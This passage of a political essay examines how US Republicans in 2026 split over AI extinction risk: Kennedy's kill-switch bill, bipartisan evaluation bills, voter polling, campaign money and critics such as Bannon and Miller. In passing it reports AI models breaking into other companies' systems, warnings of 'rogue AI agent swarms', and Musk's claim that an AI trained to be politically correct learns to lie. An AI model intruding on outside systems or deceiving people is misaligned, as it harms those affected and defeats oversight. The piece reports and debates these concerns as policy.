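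On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

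Paul was right that a vague mandate could cover harmless software, and a threshold like SB 1047's could have dealt with that. A kill switch also helps only while the model is running on computers its owner controls. But neither Paul nor Kennedy treated the danger as a progressive invention or mentioned censorship. Bolt (2026) sided with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, written for the conservative site Townhall, also arguing that Congress should understand AI better before regulating it.

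Kennedy didn't think he had much support. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

### Many bills and no vote

Kennedy's was one of several bills before Congress that month. Models had been breaking into other companies' systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with their fears of extinction. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes how this revived proposals that Republicans and Democrats had written together:

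| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Federal evaluation of advanced models, including for loss of control |
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks from large developers; state laws on AI development pre-empted for three years |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | A kill switch in powerful models; new power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |

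Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress to demand a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued, citing "rogue AI agent swarms". Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), had by then been pending for almost a year. The Senate had referred it to the commerce committee, which Cruz chairs.

None of the three bills regulates a chatbot's opinions. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill, developers would say publicly whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", much as they do under California's SB 53. Solender and Roll Call both name the calendar and opposition from Trump and Johnson as obstacles to these bills. According to Roll Call, some Democrats and AI safety advocates also disliked Trahan's bill because of its pre-emption clause.

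The administration was divided too. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), summarising a report in *The Atlantic*, lists Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among those open to regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the federal government not to interfere. Wiles and Bessent's openness to regulation doesn't show that they feared extinction, because the election was seven weeks away and they, like Cramer, may have been responding to polls. But the split shows that the people around Trump did not all share the view in the hoax posts.

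The House adjourned without acting, and at the end of the month Trump reached a voluntary agreement with the companies, which did not satisfy Hawley. On 2 October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cited a *Politico* report that Hawley's "populist push" against AI was still dividing the party.

### What Republican voters think

Republican voters don't seem to regard extinction from AI as a left-wing idea. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter rules, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen, and the poll was taken before Trump returned to office and before his attacks on AI "doomers".

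The figure is lower when the question is more demanding. *The Argument*, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The full breakdown is available only to paying subscribers. Yet only 6% of voters chose AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, stresses that a quarter of voters think humanity could go extinct and still rank other issues higher. A Republican politician who ignores the subject therefore has little to fear from voters.

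In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats said yes. Because the question combined safety with data security, some respondents will have been thinking of data theft rather than catastrophe. But the wording included slower development, the drawback that the White House emphasises, and most Republicans still favoured the rules.

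General unease about AI is also widespread. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a third of voters considered both parties inadequate on AI policy.

The parties differ more about AI's effect on jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Among those with jobs, half of the Democrats and 32% of the Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing work or hours to AI. This is a problem for Bannon, whose main argument to Republicans is about jobs.

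### Money, suspicion and Trump's lead

Conservatives who worry about AI outnumber those who want it to advance faster, but the second group has had better access to the president. In January 2026 a White House reporter told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention. Perrotta (2026) writes in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* that the investor Marc Andreessen led the coalition for rapid development, and that the other three had united against it. Even so, for most of that year federal policy was much closer to what Andreessen wanted.

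His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also spends money on elections. In August 2025 it and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political funds that can accept unlimited donations), with more than $100 million. The network backs candidates of either party who favour light national rules over state laws. The other side has less money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want AI safeguards, and the group advertised for Blackburn in her campaign for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn had led the Senate fight against the moratorium seven months before that donation, though a conservative who suspects that liberal technology money is behind AI safety can still point to it.

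Distrust of technology companies doesn't reliably lead people to support regulating them either. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans in Congress who trusted AI but distrusted the companies so much that they dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. Hawley shares that distrust but concludes that companies shouldn't assess themselves. So a populist can be persuaded either way, and the warnings are easy to dismiss because most of the loudest ones come from people who sell AI.

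Republican voters may also be taking their lead from Trump. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) shows that by June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned. Some Republicans may have relaxed because their own president was promoting AI, or Democrats could have become more worried for the same reason, but we can't tell which from party averages.

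In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, 84% of Republicans said their own party would handle AI better, and 13% preferred the Democrats (Fox News, 2026). Evidently, most Republican voters who dislike AI still trust their own party with it more than the Democrats. In September, Johnson gave them a way to stay loyal by saying that Trump was only denying that everyone would be dead in ten years, and that somebody always "created" a catastrophe before an election.

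### Critics who also attack "woke AI"

Few of these people combine the two causes as Musk does. Kennedy and the evangelical letter-writers make their case without mentioning woke chatbots, and Bannon's main targets are oligarchs. Hawley has accused technology companies of censoring conservatives for years, but his AI bill doesn't deal with political bias.

Blackburn's concerns are closer to Musk's. In late 2025 she complained that Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and she called it part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Her outline for a federal AI law, published that December, would have required the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks and high-risk systems to undergo outside audits for discrimination by political affiliation.

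DeSantis, who built much of his career on fighting "woke" institutions, also listed "online censorship of political speech" among the things states must be free to prevent. He wanted state AI laws partly to keep out woke AI, which David Sacks had warned such laws would bring in.

The fiercest warning came from Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. Miller believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity. He told an audience of nationalists and Christians that AI developers were "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith", and called the industry largely "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". He also posts on the effective altruists' online forum, where he has asked for advice on reaching conservatives. By the standards of the White House memo on effective altruism,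 he belongs to the doom network, though he is also one of its angriest critics.

These three do connect the issues, but not in the way Musk does. He argues that a machine trained to be politically correct learns to lie and may then kill. They argue that the same unaccountable companies both insult conservatives and endanger everyone, so somebody should restrain them. Their argument resembles Andreessen's claim that the same people are behind everything, except that they blame the companies instead of the regulators and want more regulation. It doesn't depend on Musk's doubtful premise that political correctness drives machines insane. It also applies to Musk, who owns one of the companies.

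### Do they cite Musk?

Conservative critics mostly quote Musk to use his words against him. Salon (2025) reports that he often features in right-wing attacks on AI because of his 2014 remark about summoning the demon. The critics pair the remark with a picture he long used on social media, in which he wore armour with the Sigil of Baphomet, an occult symbol. Musk meant the remark as a metaphor, but some religious listeners hear it more like a confession.

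Bannon counted Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman among "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and did not name a fourth. He had already called Musk "a truly evil guy" in January 2025, in a quarrel mainly about immigration. The May 2026 letter attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, which describes Musk at least as well as his competitors. Tillis pointed Trump's advisers to what "Anthropic and some of the other leaders have seen" as evidence of the danger.

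Cruz heard Musk's warning more directly than any of them. In a televised interview in 2025, Musk told him the risk of annihilation was 10% or 20%. Within months Cruz was leading the Senate's effort to stop states from regulating AI. Musk's estimate doesn't seem to have changed Cruz's mind about that, even though the two agreed about woke chatbots.

It did not always protect Musk from suspicion either. On the day of the hoax posts, two days after Musk wrote "Dario is right", the pro-Trump blogger Sundance accused him of plotting with Amodei and Barack Obama for "govt regulatory capture" of AI. In *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, Sundance (2026) also predicted that someone would stage an AI attack before the election to frighten the public into accepting controls.
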